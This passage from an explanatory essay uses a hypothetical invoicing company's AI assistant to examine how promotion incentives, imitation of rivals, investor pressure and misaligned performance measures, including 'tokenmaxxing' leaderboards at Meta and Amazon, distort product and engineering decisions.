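Employees can also favour new features without any particular boss in mind, because a launch is easier to show to whoever decides on promotions. In *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself*, a software developer who left the company in 2018 describes how this incentive changed his work. Google's managers could not promote their own staff. Instead, small committees of senior engineers and managers decided promotions. They did not know the candidate and relied on a file of recommendations, design documents and short essays. He liked the system at first because he expected strangers to show no favouritism.

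He spent his first two years on an old data pipeline that often failed without warning. He fixed dozens of bugs, wrote automated tests and documented the system for his colleagues. The few available figures made it look as though he had done harm. The bug count rose because he was finding bugs, and recorded failures rose because he had made the pipeline stop when something went wrong instead of passing on bad data. Nobody measured the time his colleagues saved. The committee turned him down, saying it could not see his impact on Google.

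He then began to ask whether each task would help his case for promotion, and skipped those that wouldn't. He avoided maintenance, and he ignored bugs unless they threatened his project's launch. His code only had to last until he was promoted. He received the highest performance rating, which went to about 5 per cent of employees. The committee praised his last six months of work but refused to promote him because six months was too short a record.

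This is one man's anecdote, told after he resigned without the promotion. His new project would also have been useful, automating work that hundreds of people did by hand. Systematic evidence on whether firms reward launches more than maintenance is hard to find, so his story shows how the incentive can work but not how common it is.

If the invoicing company's executives promote people for what they launch, the product manager faces the same choice. Suppose two in 100 payment reminders end up in clients' spam folders. Fixing this would get some plumbers paid sooner, but nothing on the screen would change. The assistant would have a launch date and a demonstration at a staff meeting. He could prefer to build the assistant even while knowing that customers don't want it. By the time the renewal figures came in, he might have been promoted to another team.

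## Copying rivals and pleasing investors

The product manager needs approval from the chief executive, who needs approval from her investors. The investors set the company's price at each funding round, and they have seen assistants in other software. Some of the company's rivals have already launched one. Whatever the chief executive thinks of the idea, she has to consider how her company will look next to those rivals.

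In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average preference of all the entrants. A sensible competitor ignores his own taste and picks the faces he thinks the others will pick. But the others are doing the same, so he has to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes called this the third degree, and believed that some people practised the fourth and fifth.

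The same reasoning applies to shares. Keynes wrote that it is not sensible to pay 25 for an investment you believe to be worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. Similarly, someone who plans to sell a stake in the invoicing company within two years gains from an assistant if the next buyer will pay more for a company that has one, even if no plumber ever opens it.

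In the newspaper competition, the right answer depends only on what the other competitors choose. The invoicing company also has customers, who will eventually use the assistant or ignore it, so its executives want both to be right about customers and to stay close to what the rest of the industry is doing.

### How matching others crowds out a company's own data

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model people who have both aims. Each player chooses a number and loses by being far from the truth or far from what the others choose. A weight *r*, between 0 and 1, sets how much matching the others matters. Each player's best choice is (1 − *r*) times their estimate of the truth, plus *r* times their estimate of the average choice. They have a private signal that nobody else sees and a public signal that everyone sees. The precision of a signal is one divided by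 the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision *a* and the private signals have precision *b*, each player gives the private signal a weight of

*b*(1 − *r*) / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))

and the public signal gets the rest.

Suppose the executives want to know what share of next year's engineering time should go to an assistant, and that the right share is the same for every company in the industry. Their own customer data (the private signal) suggests 10 per cent, while the trade press and conference speakers (the public signal) suggest 60 per cent. The private signal is four times as precise as the public one, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 4. All these figures are invented. The last column of the table gives the average squared error across the industry if every company reasons this way.

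| Weight on matching others (*r*) | Weight on own data | Engineering time for the assistant | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 27% | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 35% | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 46% | 0.53 |

The executives' honest estimate is 20 per cent in every row, but they spend 46 per cent in the last row because they expect their rivals to spend a lot.

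They expect this because they cannot see their rivals' data. In their own estimate, they give their data a weight of 0.8. To guess what the average rival believes, they must infer the rivals' data from their own, so the weight on their own data falls to 0.8 squared, or 0.64. When they guess what rivals expect the average company to believe, which is Keynes's third degree, the weight falls to 0.51. The estimates at these three steps are 20, 28 and 34 per cent. Further steps bring the estimates closer to 60, the only figure that everyone has seen, and a company that cares more about matching relies more on these later steps.

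If every company ignored the industry talk and used only its own data, the average squared error would be 0.25. Listening to the talk reduces the error when *r* is 0.5 but more than doubles it when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 0.9, the industry would do better with the public signal than without it only if the signal were more than 3.2 times as precise. This can happen even if every company acts rationally. In the model, one player's gain from matching the others is another's loss, so the industry as a whole gets nothing in return for the extra error.

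Morris and Shin add that people who give their private information less weight have less reason to acquire it. If customer interviews will count for only 0.29 of the decision, the executives may decide that the interviews aren't worth three weeks of a product manager's time. The next decision will then rest even more on what others in the industry are saying.

The model was meant mainly for financial markets and central banks, though Morris and Shin cite the economist Paul Krugman's suggestion in 2001 that firms were starting to invest in equipment and software the way traders buy shares. Nobody knows what *r* is for a software company. In laboratory versions of the game, people reason through only a limited number of steps, so real companies may overreact less than the formula implies. But the right share of engineering time probably differs between companies, and industry talk about banks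 or online shops may be a poor guide to what plumbers need. Matching rivals can also have benefits that the model leaves out. Customers gain if all invoicing programs produce files that any accountant can open, although the benefit to a plumber is less clear when a company adds a chat window because a rival has one.

### Failing in company

An executive may also copy rivals to protect her own reputation. Keynes observed that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models a similar idea. In the model, under certain conditions, managers copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This wastes information, but it can be rational for managers who worry about how the labour market will judge their ability.

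An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Investors think that half of all chief executives are good judges of the market and half are poor ones. Good judges all read the evidence the same way and are right 70 per cent of the time, while poor judges guess at random. A rival has launched an assistant, and the invoicing company's chief executive must decide whether to launch one too. Investors treat each executive's choice as a sign of what that executive believes, and later they find out whether customers want assistants. The table gives the probability they should then assign to her being a good judge, which started at 50 per cent.

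| Her choice | Customers want assistants | Customers don't want them |
|---|---|---|
| Launches, like the rival | 64% | 53% |
| Holds back | 20% | 47% |

If customers don't want assistants, she looks better for having launched one alongside her rival than for having correctly held back. Two good judges never disagree in this example, so if she chooses differently from her rival, at least one of them must be a poor judge, and investors can't be sure which. If both launch and fail, they may be good judges misled by the same evidence.

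That result depends on good judges making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, she would end up at 58 per cent if she were right alone and 38 per cent if she were wrong with the rival. Scharfstein and Stein argued that reputational herding needs this correlation, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on their paper, show that herding can occur in their model without the correlation, except in special cases. An executive who wants to look right may follow a rival simply because the rival's launch makes her think customers probably want assistants.

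Herding for reputation is hard to identify because outsiders rarely see the evidence that a manager ignored. Ten companies might launch assistants within a year because their executives fear standing out, or because ten separate customer trials went well.

Even without a rival to copy, executives can set aside their own information if stock market investors already have a view of what firms should do. In *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, Brandenburger and Polak (1996) model managers who care about the current share price. These managers may make the choice investors favour rather than the one their own better information supports, even when very many informed firms face a similar decision. They find that this behaviour uses information less efficiently than herding among profit-maximising firms. The invoicing company has no traded shares, but its valuation in the next funding round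 could have much the same effect.

Investors could correct the problem by finding out whether plumbers use the assistant, but an investor who will sell soon gains little from learning something that buyers won't have noticed by then. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein show in *Herd on the Street* that speculators with short horizons may all study the same information, even if it is unrelated to an asset's real worth. An investor could therefore ask every software company about its AI plans mainly because other investors ask the same question.

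### Looking up to date

Sociologists explain copying by an organisation's need for *legitimacy*, the support it gets for doing things in ways that others regard as proper. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations adopt widely accepted practices to gain this support, whether or not the practices make them more efficient. For a long time, much of the evidence was indirect. Researchers found that efficiency could not explain why some organisations had adopted a practice, and inferred that they had done so for legitimacy.

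In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) looked directly for the rewards among 100 of the largest US industrial companies. They studied three management techniques popular in the early 1990s: total quality management (company-wide programmes to reduce defects), self-managed teams and employee "empowerment". They counted press articles that mentioned both a company and one of these techniques, and adjusted the counts for the company's size. To check whether companies had done more than talk, they used other researchers' interviews with managers, which identified 36 of the 100 as having seriously introduced total quality management.

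Neither the press coverage nor the quality programmes led to better financial performance. Staw and Epstein looked at returns on sales, assets and equity, and followed changes over three to five years. But companies linked with the techniques rose in *Fortune* magazine's annual survey of corporate reputation, in which executives, outside directors and financial analysts rate companies in industries they know. Respondents also considered these companies more innovative and better managed. Companies that had introduced quality programmes gained about a third of a point more than the others between 1991 and 1995, on a rating that averaged 6.7. Press coverage improved a company's reputation even after Staw and Epstein allowed for whether the company had introduced a quality programme.

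Chief executives whose companies the press linked with the techniques also received higher salaries and bonuses, after adjustment for company size, past pay, financial performance and other factors. Their long-term pay, such as share options, did not rise. Staw and Epstein suggest this is because companies tie long-term pay more closely to results, while boards have more freedom to use salaries and bonuses to reward a leader who seems up to date.

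The techniques may still have done some good. Staw and Epstein point out that a quality programme might reduce defects or please customers in one division without visibly changing the profits of a huge company. If most competitors introduce similar programmes, all of them may improve and none will gain an advantage. Staw and Epstein also did not ask executives about their motives, so the executives may have adopted the techniques to improve their products and received the admiration and bonuses as a side effect.

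Fashionable information technology seems to bring similar rewards. Wang's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* studied 109 large companies between 1994 and 2003, and eight technologies that had been fashionable at some point, including e-commerce and customer databases. When press articles mentioned a company more often alongside a technology that was then gaining popularity, its reputation score rose the following year. A 1 per cent increase in these mentions went with a score 0.52 per cent higher, and the effect held even for companies that had not invested in the technology. By this logic, the invoicing company might impress some people by being quoted in an article about AI assistants, though this would not get invoices paid any sooner.

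### Spending before the value is clear

IBM (2025) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Sixty-four per cent acknowledged that fear of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The chief executives also reported that only 25 per cent of AI projects had delivered the expected return over the previous few years, and that 16 per cent had spread across the whole organisation.

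Only 37 per cent agreed that it is better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology, so at least 27 per cent must have acknowledged investing before the value was clear without agreeing with that statement. An executive can think her company is moving too early and still approve the spending, because she expects competitors to spend and investors to notice if she doesn't.

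IBM sells AI and advice on how to use it, so it profits from the fear it measured. In the study's foreword, IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, writes that leaders who aren't using AI and their own data to move forward are consciously deciding not to compete. IBM had less reason to exaggerate the disappointing returns, though a consulting business can also sell help with those. The two main figures do not show that fear caused the disappointments. The 64 per cent refers to "some technologies" in general, and the published results do not separate AI projects that began out of fear from the others. A project can also miss its expected return and still make money.

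Competitive pressure, like a promotion committee, favours work that outsiders can see. An investor watching a ten-minute demonstration of the invoicing software will notice a chat window but won't see whether invoices are paid sooner. Even executives with no strong views about chat may therefore prefer it to a less visible use of AI, such as working out the best day to send a payment reminder.

### Start-ups that need another round

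Young companies depend on investors more than most, because many run out of money unless they raise more. Paul Graham's firm Y Combinator gives the companies it backs a little money and three months of training, then presents them to other investors at Demo Day. In *Approval Extraction Advertised as Production*, Benjamin Ross Hoffman accuses Y Combinator of selecting and training founders to pass investors' tests, although Graham tells them to concentrate on making a good product.

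*Black Swan Farming*, an essay by Graham that Hoffman quotes at length, provides some of Hoffman's best evidence. Graham writes that the one thing Y Combinator can measure precisely is how well its companies raise money after Demo Day, and he calls this "not merely a useless metric, but positively misleading." Nearly all the profit comes from a few huge successes. He sees no correlation, except perhaps an inverse one, between the share of companies in a group that raise money and whether the group contains one of these successes.

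Graham explains this with a rough calculation. A big winner might return 10,000 times the investment, so Y Combinator could back a thousand failures for each winner and still end up with ten times its money. It can therefore take about ten times as much risk as the Demo Day investors, which means accepting ten times as many companies as they would. Only 10 per cent of its companies would then be good enough for those investors, or 30 per cent if Y Combinator's help triples a company's expected value. Graham writes that the real percentage is certainly far higher, but that the thought of a 30 per cent success rate makes his stomach clench. He avoids calculating the exact figure because he expects that anyone who measures it will start to optimise it.

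Hoffman also draws on a *New Yorker* profile of Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator at the time. In it, the founder of Castle, a security company, explains how the company chose a number to show investors. Installations of its product "didn't look good", so it counted the accounts it protected instead. These grew by roughly 30 per cent during the programme, and about 40 per cent of them belonged to other Y Combinator companies. Castle raised $1.8 million. The accounts may have been real users with real security problems, but the founder chose the measure because it showed growth.

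Hoffman's claim about the kind of people Y Combinator selects is harder to establish. Altman told an interviewer that his best founders answered his emails within minutes and the worst took days, though he was recalling, without exact figures, a small program he had written years earlier. Hoffman takes the quick replies as a sign that the programme favours people anxious for approval. They also fit Altman's explanation that these founders are fast and decisive, which he considers a small company's main advantage over a large one.

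A reader of Hoffman's essay replied that a start-up has little choice. Each round of investment gives it enough money to reach the next round but not to become profitable. If it misses a round, it has to stop operating and sell what it owns at a steep discount, even if it has a great product and loyal customers. An accelerator that ignored a company's ability to raise money would therefore back companies likely to fail. Another reader added that investors might stop coming to Demo Day if most of the companies there were not worth funding.

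These replies show that a company may need investors' approval before it can serve customers at all. They do not rebut Graham's calculation, because he already counts companies that fail to raise money as losses and still thinks Y Combinator should accept more of them. Unlike Y Combinator, a single founder cannot spread the risk across many companies. Hoffman also notes that only a fifth of the 500 fastest-growing private companies in America had taken outside funding, so many companies can grow without investors' approval. Some kinds of business, however, need far more money than others before they earn any.

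Suppose the invoicing company has enough money for nine months, and its executives think it has a 40 per cent chance of raising more without an assistant and a 60 per cent chance with one. If the company would close without new funding, building the assistant could be a reasonable way to keep the reminders working for 4,000 customers. But both percentages depend on guesses about what investors want. The executives could ask their investors which figures they will use to decide whether to fund the next round. If investors will look at the share of customers who renew, taking engineers off the reminders to build a chat window might reduce the company's chances.

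### When copying is sensible

If another invoicing company tested an assistant on its own customers before launching it, the executives can learn something from the launch without paying for the test. Abrahamson (1996) argues that managers follow fashions partly to learn about techniques that could help them respond to real technical and economic changes, as well as for social and psychological reasons.

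How much the executives can learn from their rivals depends on why the rivals acted. Suppose eight of the company's ten rivals have launched assistants. The executives have eight pieces of evidence if each of those rivals tested demand separately, but only two if two tested it and the other six copied them. From outside, both cases look like eight companies reaching the same conclusion. Economists call the second case an *information cascade*, in which later companies follow earlier ones regardless of their own evidence, so their choices add nothing to what others can learn.

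Returns may also come late. In IBM's survey, 85 per cent of chief executives expected their large-scale AI investments in efficiency and cost savings to pay off by 2027, and 77 per cent expected the same of investments in growth. New tools can take years to fit into a company's work, so a poor result in the first year is weak evidence of failure. But these executives run the companies that are spending the money, and they reported that three-quarters of earlier AI projects had not delivered what they expected. Profits at the companies in Staw and Epstein's study had not improved even after five years.

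Even if returns come late, the invoicing company need not launch an assistant when its rivals do. It could wait to see what they do once theirs have been available for a year. A rival that finds customers will pay extra for its assistant has better evidence of demand than it had at launch, and one that moves the button to a back menu has probably found that demand is weak. The company can also ask customers who leave where they are going and why. If 30 of the 90 customers who cancelled last quarter had moved to a rival because of its assistant (invented figures), their behaviour would give the executives a good reason to copy it. If most left because their payment reminders kept ending up in spam folders, copying the assistant would not have kept them.

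## Rewarding a measure instead of the result

Suppose the executives approve the assistant and want it finished by the spring. They offer the engineers a bonus for every feature they ship, since features are easy to count. They also want the software to be reliable, so that reminders reach the plumbers' clients on time, but they have no good way to measure each engineer's contribution to reliability. An engineer who spends a week finding out why some reminders never arrive earns no bonus for it.

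Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, described many such arrangements in a 1975 article called *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them mostly for research. Professors who neglect their students to do research are therefore doing what the university rewards, even if its leaders say they value teaching.

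Boettger and Greer (1994) reply in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that rewards which look inconsistent can help them do it. By this argument, the executives could sensibly pay for features while hoping for reliability, if they need both and expect engineers to look after reliability without extra pay. Whether this works depends on how the bonus for features affects the engineers' work on reliability.

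### When paid work crowds out unpaid work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills the tests covered and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage, which the critics preferred, can be the best policy even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

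Their clearest example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to her without some of that care. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them. If she pays only the fee, he will divide them between detail and speed as she asks. If she adds a bonus for finishing early, every hour he spends on detail costs him money, so he moves all his hours to speed and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

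The result is this extreme because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder finds all hours equally tiring and that a careless job has no value. With milder assumptions, a small bonus can be worthwhile. The argument reverses if doing one task makes the other easier. For example, a teacher who finds it easier to teach essay-writing once the class can spell should get a larger bonus for spelling than if the two were unrelated.

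An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by rewarding competing tasks less. Only the second option is available when nobody can measure the task. Employers can also split the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured work for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a salary. The invoicing company could put two engineers on reliability and exclude them from the feature bonus. Chaigneau (2026) adds in *Misaligned Agents* that firms do best to hire managers whose own preferences favour the poorly measured work. They can then offer strong bonuses for the measured work and rely on the managers' preferences to protect the rest. The invoicing company, for example, could hire an engineering manager who hates outages.

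Evidence from fast-food chains fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that McDonald's and Burger King franchised about 70 per cent of their restaurants and ran the rest themselves. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Neglect would reduce the future value of a franchisee's business, so strong rewards for this month's sales are less dangerous. People who buy a franchise may also differ from those who take a salaried job, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the incentives.

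### How much a misaligned measure costs

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties. Distortion is how much the measure misdirects effort, and risk is how much it varies for reasons outside the worker's control. The model is short enough to work through if risk is left out.

A worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, written as a list **a**. The value to the firm is **f**·**a**, the sum over all tasks of the effort on each task times what a unit of that effort is worth. The measure is **g**·**a**, the same kind of sum, but using how much a unit of effort on each task changes the measure. The worker receives a bonus of *k* for each unit of the measure. The burden of effort on the worker is half the squared length of **a**, or ½|**a**|², so each extra unit on a task is more tiring than the last.

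The worker adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives **a** = *k***g**. The firm sets the salary so that the job is just worth taking. It therefore bears the cost of the effort and keeps what is left of the value, the surplus:

*k*(**f**·**g**) − ½*k*²|**g**|²

This is largest when *k* = **f**·**g**/|**g**|², and the surplus is then (**f**·**g**)²/(2|**g**|²). If the firm could simply dictate effort, it would choose **a** = **f** and get ½|**f**|². Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, divides the first amount by the second to find the share of the attainable surplus that the firm achieves:

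(**f**·**g**)² / (|**f**|²|**g**|²)

This is the squared cosine of the angle between **f** and **g**. If the measure responds to each task in proportion to its value, the angle is zero and the firm loses nothing. If **f** and **g** are at right angles, no bonus helps the firm.

Suppose a unit of effort is worth $3,000 to the invoicing company when it goes into features and $4,000 when it goes into reliability, but the company counts only features. Then **f** = (3, 4), in thousands of dollars, and **g** = (1, 0). In the table, zero effort means what the engineers would do for their salary alone, and all the figures are invented.

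| Bonus rate | Effort on features | Effort on reliability | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 24 | 32 | −8 |
| Effort dictated | 3 | 4 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The best rate is 3, which produces a surplus of 4.5 out of a possible 12.5, or 36 per cent. Above 6, the company is worse off than with no bonus, because engineers put more effort into features than the features are worth. But executives who look only at the number of features will think each increase in the rate has worked, since the number keeps rising.

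In this version, the bonus does not reduce reliability work, because effort on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier. Budde shows that the squared cosine is correct only under that assumption, and gives a formula for tasks that interact. If each unit of effort the engineers add to features takes half a unit away from reliability, that unit of effort is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to the company. The best rate then drops from 3 to 1, and the company gets only 8 per cent of the attainable surplus. If it takes away three-quarters of a unit, the best bonus is zero, which is what the critics concluded about teachers. If the engineers tidy up old code as they add features, so that each unit also adds half a unit of reliability, the best rate is 5 and the company gets 68 per cent of the attainable surplus.

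The company could add reliability to the measure. If a unit of effort on either task raised the score by one point, so that **g** = (1, 1), the share would be 98 per cent with separate costs, although the weights are not quite right. But a reliability score would depend partly on luck, such as whether the company that hosts the software has outages. Engineers who dislike risk want higher pay to accept it. In Budde's formula, the share is multiplied by |**g**|²/(|**g**|² + *r*σ²), where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the luck. If *r*σ² is 4, the share falls from 98 per cent to 33, slightly worse than counting features alone. A firm can therefore have good reason to reward a measure it knows is incomplete.

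The count may also reward worthless work. If engineers can raise it as easily by splitting one feature into two as by building a new one, they will put equal effort into both, and the 36 per cent will fall to 18. Some measures are much easier to inflate than this one.

### Tokenmaxxing

AI models process text in units called tokens, about four characters each by OpenAI's estimate, and suppliers increasingly charge by the token. In early 2026 several large technology companies were counting the tokens their employees used, and some employees began to use as many as they could. People in the industry called this *tokenmaxxing*.

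The best-known ranking was at Meta. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), an employee built it independently and named it "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It tracked more than 85,000 employees, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The highest-ranked user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees left AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, running for hours to raise their totals.

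The news site The Information revealed the ranking in early April, and it disappeared two days later. A notice on the page said it was taken down because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told *Fortune* that the employee had chosen to take it down and that the company had not asked them to. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026) instead attributes the closure to concern that the ranking rewarded consumption, which neither the notice nor Meta's statement mentions.

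Meta had not set up this contest, but its employees had reasons to take part. Its head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and a new review system offered the best performers bonuses of 200 per cent or more. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Bosworth called the spending "easy money" and wanted no limit on it.

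Meta engineers told Gergely of *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work. One said that careless AI-written code appeared to have caused some outages. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect this neglect of quality. Gergely's rough guess was that the 60 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's prices, or perhaps $100 million or more after discounts. Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the use was pointless. One long-serving engineer suspected that usage had been the goal, because records of engineers working with AI could help train Meta's next coding model. If so, the ranking may have served Meta's purpose even when it wasted the engineers' time.

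An engineer at Microsoft, which also had a ranking, wanted to avoid seeming to use too little AI rather than to reach the top, because he was fairly new and worried about keeping his job. He asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes he planned to throw away, and gave it jobs he could have done faster himself. At Salesforce, employees could look up any colleague's spending, and many aimed to spend slightly more than the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising even if nobody is trying to spend the most.

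The practice went beyond software companies. Computing's *Tokenmaxxing* describes dashboards at JPMorgan and Disney, and reports that one Disney user prompted Claude around 460,000 times in nine working days, or more than 50,000 times a day, a rate only automated agents could produce.

### A reward that nobody had announced

Amazon had set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week, and in 2026 it began to track token use on internal leaderboards. It told employees that the figures would not affect their performance reviews. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* repeats what some of them told the *Financial Times* in May. One said there was "so much pressure to use these tools" and that some colleagues used an in-house agent program just to raise their token counts. Another did not believe the assurance about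 reviews, saying that "managers are looking at it."

In Baker's model the firm chooses the bonus rate, but employees respond to the rate they believe applies. Suppose an Amazon engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that her manager will hold a low count against her, and that this would cost her $20,000 (invented figures). Avoiding a low count is then worth $2,000 to her. Setting an agent to work on a pointless task takes her a few minutes, and Amazon pays for the computing, so even a weak suspicion that the count matters can be enough to make her raise it.

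An announcement could not easily remove the suspicion, because managers could see the figures and an engineer could not check whether they affected her manager's opinion of her. She was much like the product manager who tries to work out what his chief executive thinks, except that she could see on a dashboard which number to raise. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that several employees had this worry. They spoke to a newspaper about a practice they disliked, so their accounts cannot show how common the worry was. Some of their colleagues may have inflated their totals out of competitiveness, since a place on a leaderboard is a small reward in itself.

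Within weeks, Amazon withdrew one of the rankings, KiroRank, which scored activity on its AI coding platform. Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* reports that a group of employees had created it informally. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, he said its builders meant well but it had created extra costs. Amazon turned to "normalised deployments", a measure meant to count only useful AI-written code.

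Other companies limited spending. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and in June capped each employee at $1,500 of tokens a month (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*). At Microsoft, an executive vice president warned that divisions would get targets and could face restrictions. A cap limits the bill but doesn't distinguish useful work from pointless work, and an engineer with a demanding project may reach it first.

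When people use a product under pressure, their use is weak evidence that they want it. This applies to the 60 trillion tokens Meta's employees used in a month, just as it did to their required weekly use of Horizon Worlds. The invoicing company's executives might still read the token figure and conclude that office workers love AI assistants.

### Did the targets prompt experiment?

Companies had a reason to push employees to use AI, since a developer who never tries a tool cannot find out whether it helps. DORA, a research programme on software teams, found that about 30 per cent of developers trusted AI output a little or not at all. Writing for DORA in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) accepts that a leaderboard can encourage hesitant people to explore at little risk, and can identify heavy users who may have methods worth teaching. Gil Luria, an analyst at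 the brokerage D.A. Davidson, thought Amazon's contest unhealthy but told Roytburg that most people will not change how they work without an incentive.

The best example in favour of token leaderboards is Shopify, which makes software for online shops and built one in 2025. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he looked into what the biggest spenders were doing, so an employee with nothing to show for the tokens risked embarrassment. An automatic cut-off stopped agents whose costs suddenly jumped, and it also uncovered faults in the company's systems. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Gergely thinks it worked partly because AI tools were weaker in 2025 and developers were still mostly experimenting. Most of this account comes from Thawar, who ran the leaderboard, and Shopify's developers might have taken up the tools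 without it.

A developer who has never used AI may learn a great deal from her first few thousand tokens, while someone who already uses it every day may learn nothing from another billion. A target for weekly use mainly affects the beginner, who can meet it with a single question. A ranking by total tokens gives the daily user a reason to keep using more, because there is always someone to overtake. Ankit Jain, a company founder whom LeadDev interviewed, similarly blames firms for judging performance by a measure suited to people learning a tool.

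Conaway thinks the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. One drawback is that some developers reportedly kept their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues. Holmstrom and Milgrom had warned that this could happen when a firm rewards individual results and cannot measure how much people help their team. If the leaderboard was meant to spread good methods, it was working against that purpose.

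Evidence on results is limited. In a LeadDev survey, 58 per cent of respondents said their organisation measured AI's impact by tokens, and 57 per cent called this ineffective for judging value. Only 19 per cent called tokenmaxxing effective. A poor measure of value might still persuade people to try AI, but the survey did not show whether it had. Uber's chief operating officer said gains had not kept pace with the company's AI spending, which could be true even if many employees had learned something useful. None of these reports compares teams that had a leaderboard with similar teams that did not. A fair test would also have to check whether people who started using AI because of the leaderboard still used it, and did better work, after the leaderboard was removed.

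Amazon has made the strongest claim for usage figures. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes a memo that the company published in October 2026 for its software engineers and their managers. Amazon's engineering leaders wrote that everyone knew "how deeply flawed these metrics are", and warned that treating them as targets could raise costs and complexity. But they also wrote that token use and adoption of AI tools had so far correlated well with the outputs that matter. They considered it appropriate for engineers to use the figures carefully when thinking about their careers.

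The correlation may be real, but it does not show that pushing people to use more AI improved their work. The best teams may have adopted AI first, or teams whose work suited AI best may have found more uses for it. The memo also says that people who are not raising their "output metrics" are falling behind, but engineers can also inflate some of those metrics, such as the number of code changes.

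The memo does not say whether the figures affect formal reviews or promotions, so engineers still have to guess, as they did in May, although they now have a published statement that the figures are relevant to their careers. But Amazon also told them that finding no use for AI in their work is "a finding rather than a failing", in Tilo's paraphrase, and that they should explain the reasons to their manager. It advised managers to find out why the teams that use AI least are not using it effectively, and to check whether the heaviest users deliver correspondingly more. Engineers who trust their managers to look that closely have little reason to inflate their counts, but those who don't may still leave an agent running overnight to raise theirs.

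## When people forget what the measure stood for

An engineer who leaves an AI agent running overnight to raise her token count knows that its work is pointless. She could explain to a journalist how the count differs from the useful work it is supposed to indicate, as some of Amazon's employees did. Her manager, after checking the count every week for a year, may have forgotten the difference and sincerely believe that the team with the highest count does the best work.

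The engineer is gaming the measure, while the manager is mistaking it for the goal it stands for, an error called *surrogation*.

American veterans' hospitals are a clear case of gaming. According to Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019), they had far more patients than they could handle, but had a 14-day target for appointments and received bonuses for seeing patients promptly. In 2014 it emerged that some managers, junior and senior, had manipulated records to meet their goals. A manager who enters a false waiting time knows that the patient is still waiting, and an investigator can check the entry against the date the patient asked for an appointment.

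Surrogation leaves no such trace. Suppose two product managers at the invoicing company support the pop-up that raised weekly openings of the assistant to 1,600. One wants a bonus and knows that the number of customers chasing late invoices hasn't risen. The other thinks 1,600 openings mean 1,600 customers getting help. Both report the correct figure, so an audit would clear them. If the company dropped the bonus, the first would lose interest in the pop-up, while the second might ask for more engineers to work on it.

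People who game a measure may feel guilty or complain about it, and they can tell an investigator what the measure misses. The second product manager doesn't think he is cheating, so he has nothing to confess. His colleagues won't report him either if they watch the same dashboard and share his view.

### When following the rule becomes the purpose

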